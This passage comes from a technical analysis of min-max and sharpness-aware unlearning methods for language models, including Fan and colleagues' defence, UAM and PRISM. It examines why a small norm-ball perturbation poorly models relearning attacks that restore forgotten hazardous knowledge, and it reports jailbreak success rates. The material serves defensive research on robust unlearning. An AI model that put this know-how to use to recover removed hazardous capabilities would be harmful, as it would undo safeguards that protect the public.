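Wen, Ma and Li (2022), in *How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?*, offer a possible reason. They studied losses whose minima form a connected surface of equally good points. Minimising the one-step loss ℓ(θ + δ*) exactly would favour minima where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian is low, which does nothing about the steepest direction. The usual SAM update, which drops the extra terms, instead lowers the largest eigenvalue, as a search for the worst direction should. The errors from the two approximations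 therefore happen to offset each other.

### The penalty on slope

Putting δ* into the first-order approximation gives

ℓ_f(θ + δ*) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖∇ℓ_f(θ)‖₂

The min-max forget term is therefore roughly the ordinary forget loss plus a penalty on the length of its gradient. When this gradient is small, an attacker's first small step recovers little of the forgotten knowledge.

The derivative of this penalty brings in curvature. Since ‖g‖₂ is the square root of gᵀg, its derivative is Hg/‖g‖₂ = Hv, and the gradient of the whole expression is

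∇ℓ_f(θ) + ρHv

The vector Hv is the rate at which the forget gradient changes as the weights move along v. The training algorithm gets Hv without computing a Hessian, because the forget gradient at the perturbed weights is approximately g + Hδ* = g + ρHv. In the worked example, ρHv is (0.991, 0.013), exactly the difference between the forget gradients at the perturbed and original weights. Other methods penalise the gradient norm or the curvature directly.

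Curvature also affects the worst-case loss itself, through the next term of the expansion:

ℓ_f(θ + δ*) ≈ ℓ_f(θ) + ρ‖g‖₂ + ½ρ²vᵀHv

At the start of the worked example, the slope term is 0.303 and the curvature term is 0.049. In *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that the slope term dominates for most of training with SAM, and that curvature becomes comparable only late, when gradients are small. The two terms are equal when ‖g‖₂ = ½ρvᵀHv. With a curvature of 10 along v and Fan and colleagues' radius of 0.01, that is a gradient length of 0.05.

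To remedy this, Wang and colleagues fix the predicted rise in the loss at a budget σ by setting the radius to σ/‖g‖₂, up to a cap. The slope term is then constant, so curvature accounts for the rest of the rise. If this method were used to defend against relearning, the radius would grow as the forget gradient shrank, so it would no longer describe how far an attacker can move the weights.

Unlearning also differs from ordinary SAM, where training on a single loss can approach a point with zero gradient. Unlearning usually stops where the gradients of the forget and retain losses oppose each other, so the forget gradient, and therefore the slope penalty, can stay large until the end of training.

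### Does training drive Hv to zero?

Fan and colleagues infer that min-max training drives ‖Hv‖ to zero, which would make the forget loss flat along v. If so, a small attack in that direction would barely change the forget gradient. The inference doesn't follow from the update rule. To first order in ρ, training comes to rest when

∇ℓ_f + ρHv + λ∇ℓ_r = 0

This condition requires the three terms to cancel, and they can do so while all of them are large. Rearranging it gives

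‖Hv‖ = ‖∇ℓ_f + λ∇ℓ_r‖ / ρ

‖Hv‖ is zero only at points where the ordinary unlearning objective is also stationary. Elsewhere, ‖Hv‖ can be large even when the mismatch between the forget and retain gradients is small, because the mismatch is divided by the small radius ρ. At ρ = 0.01, a mismatch of length 0.1 is consistent with a ‖Hv‖ of 10.

The two-weight model is a counterexample. Its forget loss has a fixed Hessian with eigenvalues 10 and 1, so ‖Hv‖ is always at least 1. With ρ = 0.05 and the other settings unchanged, training from (0.3, 0.4) settles at about (0.045, 0). There, along θ₁, the forget gradient is 0.455, ρHv is 0.5 and the retain gradient is −0.955, which sum to zero. During training, ‖Hv‖ rises from 9.91 to 10, the highest value possible in this model.

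The inference is still invalid without the retain loss. Wen and colleagues prove that, on a bowl-shaped quadratic loss, SAM with a small enough step size turns the gradient towards the direction of greatest curvature, so ‖Hv‖ tends to the largest eigenvalue. The weights also never reach the minimum. With the forget loss above, ρ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, they end up alternating between θ₁ = 0.033 and θ₁ = −0.033.

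To first order, the method still minimises the forget loss plus a penalty on its slope, so it favours weights where an attacker gains little from a small step. A real network's Hessian varies with the weights, unlike the one in the example, so training may also reach flatter regions, but the resting condition doesn't guarantee this.

Wen and colleagues prove a stronger result for SAM on a single loss. Once the weights are close to a connected surface of minima, SAM moves along it towards points where the largest eigenvalue is lower. *The Dynamics of Sharpness-Aware Minimization* describes this motion as a large bounce across a ravine with a slow drift towards its wider parts. The drift comes from a third derivative, the rate at which the curvature changes.

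Unlearning doesn't meet the conditions of this theorem. GradDiff's forget loss has no minimum, and NPO's only approaches its lowest value as the probability of the forget text goes to zero. The proof also assumes that each step uses either the full dataset or a single example, and Wen and colleagues note that the alignment it relies on can fail for batch sizes in between.

The drift is also slow, taking a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ²), which is a billion for ρ = 0.01 and a step size η of 0.00001. The constant of proportionality depends on the loss, and language models are normally trained with a different optimiser, so this figure doesn't predict the number of steps in practice. Still, it gives little reason to expect the drift to matter in a short unlearning run.

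### How close does one step come to the worst case?

In the worked example, one step finds a forget loss of 0.8819, close to the true maximum of 0.8821 within the ball. One step gets this close because the gradient already points almost exactly along the direction of greatest curvature.

The gradient direction and the worst-case direction can also differ. At θ = (0, 0.05), the gradient of the same forget loss points entirely along θ₂, the direction in which the loss is flattest. A step of length 0.1 along the gradient raises the loss by 0.01, while a step of the same length along θ₁ would raise it by 0.05. The one-step search therefore misses four-fifths of the possible increase, because the gradient close to a minimum may carry no information about the steepest direction.

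Experiments on image classifiers show the same weakness. Foret and colleagues found one step adequate for most of training but less accurate near convergence. At the end of training on CIFAR-10, their estimate of sharpness, the increase in training error inside the ball, was 0.17 with one inner step and 2.26 with five. On CIFAR-100, the estimates were 0.82 with one step and 2.82 with five. Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared one step with 100 steps at a radius of 0.1. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network and batches of 1,024 images, the sharpness found with 100 steps was up to ten times as high. The gap tended to be smaller for smaller batches.

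However, searching more accurately for the worst-case weight change did little to improve generalisation. On CIFAR-10, Foret and colleagues measured a test error of 2.77% with either one or five search steps, and Andriushchenko and Flammarion saw no noticeable improvement from training with ten. The extra steps mainly made the same radius ρ act like a larger one, so the best value of ρ fell from 0.1 to 0.05.

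Chen and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, help explain how SAM can work with such a rough search. They plotted the loss around networks during training and found that the gradient at the perturbed weights points closer to the true maximum than the gradient at the original weights does. Updating against the gradient at the perturbed weights therefore moves the weights more directly away from the worst nearby point. In the worked example, a step of length 0.1 along that gradient would be (0.0995, 0.0103), almost identical to the true worst perturbation of (0.0995, 0.0102).

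In real networks, Chen and Zhou found that the direction was often inaccurate and that its quality varied widely during training. In their simulations on two-dimensional surfaces, adding inner steps could make the direction less accurate. The steps follow a curved path uphill, so the gradient at the end of the path may point the wrong way when the algorithm applies it at the starting weights. Chen and Zhou's method instead measures the loss in several directions at the edge of the ball and moves the weights away from the point with the highest loss.

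Missing the maximum matters for SAM only if test error increases, whereas in unlearning the missed maximum is a stronger attack within the same radius. A developer can look for such an attack after training by running a longer search within that radius, though even this gives only a lower bound on the worst case.

The image-classifier figures also don't measure the gap for language models. One step is accurate when ρ times the curvature is small compared with the length of the forget gradient, so the search is probably least reliable for NPO late in training, when that gradient has shrunk.

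## How are forgetting and retained ability weighed against each other?

The developer sets two numbers in the min-max objective, the radius ρ and the retain weight λ. λ determines how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. At λ = 2, a change to the model's weights that raises the retain loss by 0.1 lowers the total only if it cuts the forget term by more than 0.2.

### λ as the price of a limit

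Suppose the developer instead set a ceiling c on the retain loss and looked for the lowest forget loss beneath it:

min over θ of ℓ_f(θ), subject to ℓ_r(θ) ≤ c

The usual way to enforce a ceiling c on the retain loss ℓ_r(θ) is to add λ(ℓ_r(θ) − c) to the forget loss, where the multiplier λ is zero or larger. Since λc doesn't depend on the weights, minimising this sum for a fixed λ is the same as minimising the weighted objective, the forget loss plus λ times the retain loss. Any weights that minimise it therefore have the lowest forget loss possible at their level of retain loss. The multiplier is roughly how far the forget loss would fall for each unit added to the ceiling.

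In the two-weight model from the worked example, ordinary unlearning with λ = 1 settles at θ₁ = 0.091, with a forget loss of 0.041 and a retain loss of 0.413. Raising the ceiling on retain loss to 0.423 would let the forget loss fall to 0.032, a trade-off close to the one-for-one rate that λ = 1 implies.

A limit is easier to choose than a weight, because the developer can state it before training. Choi and colleagues set a limit on forgetting by requiring the ordinary training loss on the forget set, L_f, to reach a threshold α. Their multiplier m therefore applies to the forget term and corresponds to 1/λ. At each step they replace m with m + μ(α − L_f), or with zero if that is negative, where μ is a positive constant. If L_f stays above α, m eventually reaches zero and training optimizes only retained ability. Weighted GradDiff has no threshold at which it stops increasing forgetting,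 so the number of training steps affects how much the model forgets as much as λ does.

A single λ also multiplies an average over the retain set, which can hide severe damage to the examples most like the forget set. In *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*, Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026) address this in two phases. They first raise the forget-set loss while preserving accuracy on less related data, then limit the damage to closely related data. On WMDP, Fan and colleagues used general Wikipedia text as the retain set, so even a large λ gave little direct protection to knowledge of ordinary biology.

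### Why λ means nothing across methods

Fan and colleagues searched very different ranges of λ for different methods and benchmarks:

| Method and benchmark | Range of λ |
|---|---|
| NPO and GradDiff on WMDP | 1 to 2.5 |
| NPO on MUSE | 0.25 to 1 |
| RMU on WMDP | 800 to 1600 |

The retain and forget losses are in different units, and λ converts one into the other, so RMU's larger λ doesn't make it hundreds of times as protective of retained ability. If a developer multiplied the forget loss by 10, λ would also have to rise tenfold to give the same solution. RMU's retain loss starts at zero, because the model is initially identical to the one it is compared with, while its forget loss starts high. A small drift on ordinary text therefore adds very little to the total loss unless λ is large.

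NPO and GradDiff can use the same range of λ because their forget gradients start out identical. A fixed λ protects retained ability more as an NPO run proceeds, because NPO's multiplier on each passage's forget gradient falls. Once the multiplier on a passage falls to 0.18, λ = 1 with NPO weighs retention against that passage about as heavily as λ = 5.5 does with GradDiff. Choi and colleagues also note that the best coefficient depends on the dataset, the model and the share of data to forget.

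The optimiser can also shift the balance towards forgetting. AdamW, a common choice for language models, divides each weight's update by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. If the forget gradient is much larger than the retain gradient, it dominates that measure and the retain part of the step shrinks. Choi and colleagues keep separate running measures for the two losses to reduce this interference.

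### How the radius shifts the balance

A larger ρ can change the balance even if λ stays the same. The perturbed forget gradient is approximately g + ρHv. With g_r for the retain gradient, a small training step lowers the retain loss only if

λ > −(g + ρHv)ᵀg_r / ‖g_r‖²

At the start of the worked example, the perturbation makes the forget gradient a third longer, from 3.03 to 4.01. It also turns the gradient slightly further against the retain gradient, as the cosine between them goes from −0.80 to −0.81. The smallest λ that protects the retain loss rises from 2.98 to 4.04. If a developer chose λ = 3.5 for training without perturbation, this step would improve retained ability, but the same λ with perturbation would reduce it.

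The perturbation can also shorten the forget gradient. This happens near a maximum of the forget loss, where the loss curves downwards. GradDiff usually starts there, because a model before unlearning is near a minimum of its training loss. The developer can't work out the right correction to λ in advance and has to tune the two numbers together.

In the two-weight model, ordinary unlearning with λ = 0.48 settles at the same weights as min-max training with λ = 1 and ρ = 0.05, so the perturbation has the same effect as lowering the retain weight λ. Raising λ to 1.55 in the min-max version restores the original retain loss, but it also restores the original weights and so removes the extra protection.

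A language model has far more freedom, because many settings of its weights give the same retain loss with different slopes in the forget loss, and min-max training can select among them. Still, a model may resist relearning better simply because it was unlearned more aggressively, at the expense of other abilities, so a fair comparison requires equal utility before the attack. Fan and colleagues come close to this in their main comparisons, but they don't report whether a larger λ would have prevented the loss of retained knowledge at ρ = 0.1.

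### Should the retain loss face a perturbation too?

Choi and colleagues seek stability by perturbing the retain loss. This stability would help a legitimate user who downloads the unlearned model and fine-tunes it for another purpose. It may also help an attacker, who needs a working model too, so a developer concerned only with attackers has little reason to accept its drawbacks.

The second perturbation requires a fourth gradient per training step. It offsets some of the shift in balance because it can lengthen the retain gradient too. In the worked example, a radius of 0.1 lengthens the retain gradient by 12% and the forget gradient by 33%, so λ would still need tuning.

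### A different game: Unlearning-Aware Minimization

*Unlearning-Aware Minimization* (UAM), a NeurIPS 2025 paper, also perturbs the weights to maximise a "forget loss", but the term has the opposite sign. Cai, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning*, write a template for the part of the method that chooses the perturbation:

min over θ of L_r(θ + δ*), where δ* maximises L_f(θ + δ) over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ

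Here L_f and L_r are ordinary training losses, so a high L_f means the model has forgotten, whereas a high forget loss in Fan and colleagues' objective means it remembers. UAM's perturbation therefore simulates further forgetting, and the outer step repairs the resulting damage to retained ability.

| Method | The perturbation makes the model | Loss that training lowers at the perturbed weights |
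|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | remember the forget set | forget loss |
| Choi and colleagues | remember the forget set; separately, lose retained ability | forget loss and retain loss |
| UAM | forget more of the forget set | retain loss |

UAM uses different losses for its perturbation and its outer step, so the template is a bi-level problem rather than a min-max problem over a single loss. In the two-weight model, a forgetting step of length 0.1 from (0.3, 0.4) leads to about (0.201, 0.387). The retain gradient there is (−0.799, 0.387), compared with (−0.7, 0.4) at the starting weights, so the correction pushes θ₁ more strongly towards 1, where the retain loss is lowest. This outer step does not simulate an attacker.

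UAM reportedly balances forgetting and retention better than earlier methods on three image-classification datasets and on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions. These results don't show that the forgetting survives fine-tuning.

*OFMU* (2025) has a related structure. Its inner step maximises the ordinary loss on the forget set minus a penalty for similarity between the forget and retain gradients. Choi and colleagues describe its outer step as restoring utility.

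### Removing the conflict between gradients

Weight updates that make a model forget one set of data can damage its performance on the data it should retain. The penalty in *OFMU* addresses this general problem, which *Learning to Unlearn while Retaining* (2025) also describes. Cai and colleagues measured this conflict as the cosine of the angle between the gradients of L_f and L_r. A positive cosine means that the same weight change raises both losses, so forgetting reduces retained ability. The cosine was positive in every setting they measured. It was low when the forget set was a whole class of images, and high when it was a random tenth of the images or facts from TOFU.

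At radius ρ, UAM's perturbation changes the retain loss by about ρ‖g_r‖ times the cosine between the perturbation and the retain gradient g_r. Cai and colleagues avoid this first-order change by keeping the perturbation perpendicular to g_r. They remove the forget gradient's component along g_r, then rescale the remainder to length ρ. The retain loss then changes only through curvature, by at most a constant times ρ².

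The restriction weakens the forgetting step. If the angle between the gradients is φ, the predicted rise in L_f is multiplied by sin φ. The step keeps 87% of its effect when cos φ is 0.5, and 44% when cos φ is 0.9. Cai and colleagues' method came closest to the accuracy of retrained models in every image-classification setting they tried, but they describe it only as competitive on TOFU and WMDP.

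### PRISM: perturbing weights and representations

*Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (Yan, Liu and Jiang, 2025) combines such a projection with Fan and colleagues' defence. The resulting method, PRISM, is meant to resist both relearning and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get forbidden answers without changing the weights.

PRISM starts with a probe, a small classifier that reads the original model's representations at one layer and separates forget-set text from retain-set text. Yan and colleagues train the probe on each representation z and on a worst-case version of it:

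z + ε sign(∇_z L_probe), with ε = 0.01

This is the one-step solution for the p = ∞ norm, applied to a representation instead of the weights. They then freeze the probe and train the language model so that the probe classes its representations of forget-set text as harmless. The second min-max problem is in the weights:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ρ of [ℓ_NPO(θ + δ) + γ ℓ_probe(θ + δ)]

The loss ℓ_probe is low when the probe classes the forget text as harmless, and γ sets how much this loss counts. PRISM runs the two maximisations at different stages, attacking representations only while the probe is learning and perturbing only the model's weights during unlearning.

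The last component removes the conflict between gradients. With g̃_f for the forget gradient at the perturbed weights, PRISM replaces it with

g̃_f − (g̃_fᵀg_r / ‖g_r‖²) g_r

and then adds the weighted retain gradient. The subtraction also removes any part of the forget gradient that would have helped retention.

Projection puts the two parts of the update at right angles, so neither can cancel the other, and λ sets how fast the retain loss falls instead of how the two losses are weighed against each other. With very small steps and any positive λ, the two-weight model would drift to (1, 0), where the retain loss is zero and the forget loss is 5. A large model has more directions in which it can forget without such a trade-off.

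PRISM's training also departs from this ideal. It computes gradients on batches of four examples, which may not represent the whole retain set, and AdamW rescales each weight's update separately, so the final step is generally not at right angles to g_r. On MUSE Books, retained knowledge still fell from 69.4 to 49.6.

That was still much better than the other methods that made the model forget the books. In Yan and colleagues' main test, every method below scored zero on both forget-set measures before the attack, while the original model scored 99.7 for verbatim memorisation and 45.9 for knowledge of the forget set.

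| MUSE Books | Retained knowledge before attack | After 50 steps | After 75 steps | After 100 steps | Verbatim memorisation after 100 | Forget-set knowledge after 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 31.3 | 32.6 | 52.9 | 61.3 | 20.6 | 34.1 |
| NPO with a retain loss | 30.3 | 25.0 | 49.3 | 57.4 | 17.6 | 33.8 |
| NPO with SAM | 32.8 | 8.7 | 29.0 | 60.7 | 15.6 | 35.4 |
| PRISM | 49.6 | 46.6 | 61.6 | 63.2 | 6.8 | 33.0 |

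PRISM limited the recovery of verbatim text better than the other methods, but knowledge of the books returned almost equally under all four. On MUSE News, the attack restored most of what each method with usable retained knowledge had removed. After 100 steps, the verbatim score was 56.0 for PRISM and 53.3 for NPO with SAM, compared with 58.3 for the original model.

On WMDP, PRISM greatly reduced the models' general ability along with the targeted knowledge. It cut Llama-2-7B's biology accuracy from 48.9% to 25.1%, but MMLU accuracy also fell from 41.8% to 26.2%, barely above guessing. On the stronger Ministral-8B, biology accuracy fell from 55.2% to 32.3% and MMLU from 64.0% to 38.5%. The forget set included paraphrased WMDP questions, which made this an easier test of forgetting than the usual benchmark. PRISM resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than NPO with SAM. Multi-turn attacks on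 Llama-2-7B succeeded 19.6% of the time after PRISM and 24.1% after NPO with SAM.

Yan and colleagues give each method a single score, and PRISM ranks first in every setting. The score needs careful interpretation because it multiplies measures rescaled so that the worst method on each gets zero. On MUSE News, NPO with SAM scored 0 overall because it had the worst privacy-leakage figure, 109.56, though NPO with a retain loss was nearly the same at 109.49.

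Removing PRISM's components one at a time on MUSE Books helps show what each contributes. Without the weight perturbation, verbatim memorisation after 100 steps rose from 6.8 to 16.7, while retained knowledge before the attack fell only from 49.6 to 45.6. Without the projection, retained knowledge before the attack was 32.6, close to that of NPO with SAM. The projection added about 2% to the time per step, and the weight perturbation added 35%.

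The projection may also make a larger radius practical. When Yan and colleagues raised PRISM's ρ from 0.01 to 0.1, retained knowledge fell from 46.1 to 42.6, a much smaller loss than Fan and colleagues saw without projection. Verbatim memorisation after the attack fell from 11.6 to 5.1.

### Why did NPO with SAM lose utility during relearning?

The fall from 32.8 to 8.7 after 50 relearning steps is surprising, because the attack trains on Harry Potter text and the retain set is an encyclopedia about the same world. Yan and colleagues speculate that unlearning had left the model unstable, so that small weight changes disrupt what it retains.

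The fall in retained knowledge doesn't contradict Fan and colleagues' results, because they reported retained knowledge on MUSE only before the attack. Their scores of 34.7 for NPO and 35.5 for NPO with SAM were close to the 31.3 and 32.8 that Yan and colleagues measured before their own attack. Fan and colleagues' attack was stronger, since it brought NPO's verbatim memorisation back to 67.5, compared with 20.6 after 100 steps in Yan and colleagues' study. If retained knowledge recovers as relearning continues, a utility score taken after the stronger attack would probably have missed the fall.

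Fan and colleagues also trained for longer, using ten epochs, or passes through the data, while Yan and colleagues used one epoch on the books. Yan and colleagues found that with more training steps, the utility of NPO with SAM dropped to near zero even without an attack. Both groups used the same learning rate and β, so some other setting, perhaps the batch size or the retain weight, must explain why Fan and colleagues' model kept its utility over the longer run.

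The retain weight may have put NPO with SAM at a disadvantage in Yan and colleagues' comparison. On MUSE Books, they set a coefficient called "coeff" to 1.0 for NPO with SAM and to 2.5 for PRISM and NPO with a retain loss. They don't define it, but it is most likely the retain weight λ, because a separate coefficient multiplies the NPO loss. PRISM without its probe and projection is essentially NPO with SAM at PRISM's settings. That version's score fell from 30.5 to 21.5 after 50 steps, a much smaller drop than that of NPO with SAM, though its utility before the attack was no higher.

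Other results suggest that the fall isn't specific to SAM. When the attacker had only 100 passages, retained knowledge after 50 steps was 6.0 for NPO with a retain loss, 18.4 for NPO with SAM and 38.9 for PRISM. With 200 passages, the figures were 30.4, 19.5 and 24.9. In the main test, PRISM without its projection fell to 1.3, but removing the probe as well raised the figure to 21.5. Because the scores vary this much between similar runs, they are weak evidence about any single component.

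The loss of utility only delays an attacker, because utility recovers during the attack. After 100 steps of the attack, the model trained by NPO with SAM scored 60.7 on retained knowledge, nearly double its score before the attack, and had regained about three-quarters of the original model's knowledge of the forget set.

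## How well does a small norm ball represent a real attacker?

The min-max objective models the attacker as a single vector δ, with norm at most ρ, that raises the forget loss the most. A real attacker runs ordinary fine-tuning, which usually lowers the next-token loss, whatever forget loss the defender chose. Fine-tuning takes many steps, can change any layer, and has no limit on how far it moves the weights.

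### Does the attacker's loss match the forget loss?

L is the next-token loss on a passage, −log p_θ(y|x). GradDiff's forget loss is the average of −L, so a weight change that raises the forget loss by 0.1 lowers the average next-token loss by exactly 0.1, and the two losses are flat in the same places.

Hu and colleagues showed that real attackers can succeed without the forget set. This doesn't make the simulated attack too weak, because a step that lowers the loss on some other text can't raise the forget loss more than the worst step of the same length can.

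NPO also matches fine-tuning as long as there is only one passage. Its loss depends on the weights only through L:

ℓ_NPO = (2/β) log(1 + e^(−β(L − L_ref)))

where L_ref is the original model's loss on the passage. The expression falls whenever L rises, so the point in the ball with the highest NPO loss is also the point with the lowest next-token loss.

With several passages, the simulated attack and fine-tuning move the weights in different directions, because NPO's gradient weights each passage by its own multiplier, W = 2r^β/(1 + r^β). Suppose two passages have next-token gradients of equal length at right angles, and the model has unlearned only the second, so their multipliers are 1 and 0.18. The simulated attack then goes almost entirely toward relearning the first passage. On the second, it makes less than a fifth of the progress that fine-tuning on that passage alone would make with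 a step of the same length.

The multiplier also flattens the loss. For one passage, the gradient and Hessian of NPO's loss are

∇ℓ_NPO = −W ∇L
∇²ℓ_NPO = βW(1 − W/2) ∇L ∇Lᵀ − W ∇²L

Every term contains W. As the model forgets the passage, W approaches zero and the NPO loss becomes flat, however steep L remains. With β = 0.1, W falls to 0.01 once L has risen by about 53. For a 500-token passage, this requires each token's probability to drop by only 10% on average. A weight change that then lowers L by 1 raises the NPO loss by only about 0.01.

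For one passage, min-max training penalizes slope by roughly ρW‖∇L‖. Training can reduce this penalty without making L any flatter, because forgetting the passage further lowers W. A flat NPO loss is therefore poor evidence that fine-tuning will progress slowly.

An upper bound on the NPO loss carries over to L better than flatness does. With β = 0.1, if the loss on one passage stays below 1 everywhere in the ball, then L stays at least 29.7 above its original value there. This limits how far an attacker can lower L inside the ball, but it doesn't limit how steeply L falls at the boundary.

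RMU's forget loss doesn't use next-token probabilities, and the simulated attack pushes a representation straight away from the random target. Whether that restores anything depends on the small gap that unlearning left between the representation and the target. Suppose a representation has two numbers, the target is (10, 0), the original model produced (0, 1), and the unlearned model produces (10, −1). The fastest way to move away from the target is to lower the second number further, which moves the representation away from the original one.

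RMU also provides the clearest case of a flat forget loss alongside a steep next-token loss. On Zephyr-7B, its forget loss is computed from the representations at layer 7, which the weights of layers 8 to 32 can't affect. The forget loss is therefore exactly flat in those weights, while the next-token loss depends on all of them. The flatness would be harmless if the layer 7 representations were identical for all hazardous text, because later layers would have no differences to use. But RMU only brings them close to the target, and fine-tuning may be able to teach the later layers to use the differences that remain.

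### How far does fine-tuning move the weights?

An attacker who uses AdamW probably leaves the ball at the first full-sized step. At the first step, the running measure by which AdamW divides each weight's update contains only the current gradient. The division leaves little more than the gradient's sign, so nearly every weight moves by the learning rate. Zephyr-7B has about 7.2 billion weights. At a learning rate of 0.00001, the length of the change is

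√7,200,000,000 × 0.00001 ≈ 0.85

or about 85 times ρ = 0.01. This is an estimate, not a measurement. The learning rate is an ordinary one: Zhang and colleagues used AdamW at 0.00001 for all their fine-tuning and unlearning of a 7-billion-weight model on TOFU. They also raised the rate gradually from zero over the first epoch, which makes the earliest steps shorter. Fan and colleagues don't state the optimiser or learning rate of their relearning attack, so the distance in their experiments could be different.

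Later steps add to the distance, but not in proportion to their number. Fifty steps of 0.85 would end about 42 from the start if they all went in the same direction, but only about 6 if their directions were unrelated.

A ball of radius 0.01 is small compared with how far unlearning itself moves a model's weights. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, four dense methods (gradient ascent, GradDiff, NPO and RMU), run on TOFU without SAM, moved a 1-billion-weight Llama model by between 0.57 and 0.88, and a 3-billion-weight one by between 0.94 and 1.5. These are distances from the original model to the unlearned one, so they don't measure an attack. But the original model still has all the knowledge, and an attacker who moved the weights straight back to it would leave the ball before covering 2% of the distance.

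The same figures suggest that repeated steps partly cancel out or shrink. For the 1-billion-weight model, the estimated length of a single AdamW step at a learning rate of 0.00001 is about 0.35. If the unlearning runs used a similar rate, each ended within two and a half step lengths of its starting weights.

The optimiser matters as much as the learning rate. In plain gradient descent, the length of a step is the learning rate times the length of the gradient. At a learning rate of 0.00001 and a gradient length of 1, an attacker would need 1,000 steps in a straight line to reach the boundary of the ball.

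### Does distance exaggerate the gap?

AdamW covers so much distance partly because it moves every weight by the same amount, including weights that hardly affect the forget loss. It is fairer to compare how much each attack raises that loss. To first order, the simulated attack raises it by ρ‖g‖₂, where g is the gradient of the forget loss. An AdamW step on the forget set raises GradDiff's forget loss by η‖g‖₁, the learning rate times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If the gradient is spread evenly over k weights and is zero elsewhere, the AdamW step raises the loss η√k/ρ times as much as the simulated attack does.

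| Share of the 7.2 billion weights with a gradient | Effect of one AdamW step, relative to the simulated attack |
|---|---|
| All | 85 times |
| 1% | 8.5 times |
| About 1 million weights | the same |

Real gradients are uneven, so the true ratio is probably well below 85. But the simulated attack is as strong as one AdamW step only if almost all of the gradient is concentrated in about one in every 7,000 weights.

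These figures assume that ρ limits the length of δ across all the perturbed weights together, as in Fan and colleagues' published algorithm, which rescales the whole perturbation by one gradient norm. If each of the model's roughly 290 weight arrays had its own radius of 0.01, the total length could reach 0.17, still only a fifth of the estimated AdamW step.

Numerical precision could make the simulated attack weaker still. Fan and colleagues' research group, OPTML-Group, published one of its models, *GradDiff-Unlearned w/ SAM Model on Task "WMDP"*, with weights stored in BF16, a 16-bit number format. Near 0.02, a typical size for a weight, neighbouring BF16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart. A perturbation of length 0.01 spread evenly over 7.2 billion weights changes each by a thousandth of that gap. The saved file doesn't show whether training also held the weights in BF16. If it did, most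 weights would round back to their old values, and only those with unusually large gradients, or very small weights, would change. If training instead kept a 32-bit copy of the weights and converted it at the end, as many programs do, this rounding would not affect the perturbation.

Rounding also shows that distance alone is a poor measure of how much a weight change affects a model. Converting a 32-bit model of this size to BF16 moves its weights a total distance of about 3, again estimated for weights near 0.02. That is 300 times ρ, but it normally has almost no effect on the model's behavior because the rounding errors point in no particular direction.

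### What happens when the ball gets larger?

The obvious remedy is a larger radius. But every radius in Fan and colleagues' sweep on MUSE Books was small beside the estimated AdamW step:

| ρ | ρ as a share of one AdamW step (estimate) | Verbatim memorisation after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| No SAM | – | 67.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.1% | 70.9 |
| 0.01 | 1% | 58.4 |
| 0.1 | 12% | 53.0 |

Increasing the ball's radius from 0.01 to 0.1 cut the recovered text by only 5.4 points but reduced retained knowledge by a third, to 23.9. This loss occurred while the ball was still much too small to contain a single ordinary fine-tuning step.

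In the sweep, a radius of 0.01 lowered verbatim memorisation by 9.1 points, which is surprising if the attack left the ball at its first full step, because the guarantee held only inside the ball. Retained knowledge was no lower than with plain NPO, so the reduction didn't come from a general loss of knowledge. Some of it may be chance, since the smallest radius did 3.4 points worse than no SAM. The rest more likely arose because training against nearby perturbations also changes the loss further out.

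### Many steps and any layer

The simulated attack computes one gradient and follows it in a straight line. A fine-tuning program computes a new gradient after every step, so it can exploit changes that only work in combination. Such combinations are common because layers multiply one another's effects. Suppose the forget loss rises by δ₁δ₂, where δ₁ and δ₂ are changes to weights in two different layers. The slope is zero at the starting point. The largest possible rise is 0.00005 within a radius of 0.01 and 0.5 within a radius of 1, so a radius 100 times as large allows 10,000 times the damage. A search inside the small ball would barely detect this weakness.

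An attacker can also choose which layers to change. RMU trains only layers 5 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, and a perturbation confined to those layers simulates an attacker who doesn't change the first four. When Fan and colleagues perturbed layers 1 to 7 instead, the model resisted relearning better. This supports their explanation that RMU is weak because the attacker can change weights that the defender ignored. Perturbing later layers as well wouldn't help, because RMU's forget loss has no gradient in layers 8 to 32, so the training can't simulate an attack on those 25 layers at any radius.

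The attacker's data also limit which weights fine-tuning can change, and a norm ball doesn't account for this. In a linear layer, each weight's gradient has the weight's input as a factor, so fine-tuning can't change weights whose inputs are zero on the attacker's data. *Distance Is Not Enough* points out that an attacker with only retain data won't change weights that respond only to forget text, while an attacker who also has forget data can change them.

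That paper's results also count against judging robustness by any single distance. On the 3-billion-weight model, the team measured how much forgotten text became extractable again, averaged over three kinds of relearning:

| Method | Distance moved by unlearning | Average rise in extraction score after relearning |
|---|---|---|
| NPO | 1.5 | 0.106 |
| Selective pruning | 192 | 0.204 |
| The paper's own pruning method | 182 | 0.049 |

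Both pruning methods set chosen weights to zero and moved the model nearly the same distance, but one lost four times as much of its forgetting as the other. NPO moved the model less than a hundredth as far as selective pruning did and resisted the attack better. Across both model sizes, the rank correlation between distance and recovery was −0.36 under relearning on forget and retain data together. Excluding the paper's own method, it was −0.10, close to no relationship. The more resistant pruning method's resistance came with lower utility, 0.50 before the attack compared with 0.66 for NPO.

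### Why the same radius means different things for different weights

A radius of 0.01 has no fixed meaning, even for one model, because rescaling a network's layers can change its sharpness without changing its behaviour. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) shows that, for a common type of network, one can build equivalent networks at arbitrarily sharper minima.

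In a model whose output is the product θ₁θ₂, the weights (1, 1), (3, 1/3) and (100, 0.01) all give an output of 1. Within a radius of 0.1, an attacker can raise the output to 1.15 from (1, 1), to 1.30 from (3, 1/3), and to about 11 from (100, 0.01). The increase is larger when the weights are unbalanced because any change to the small weight is multiplied by the large one.

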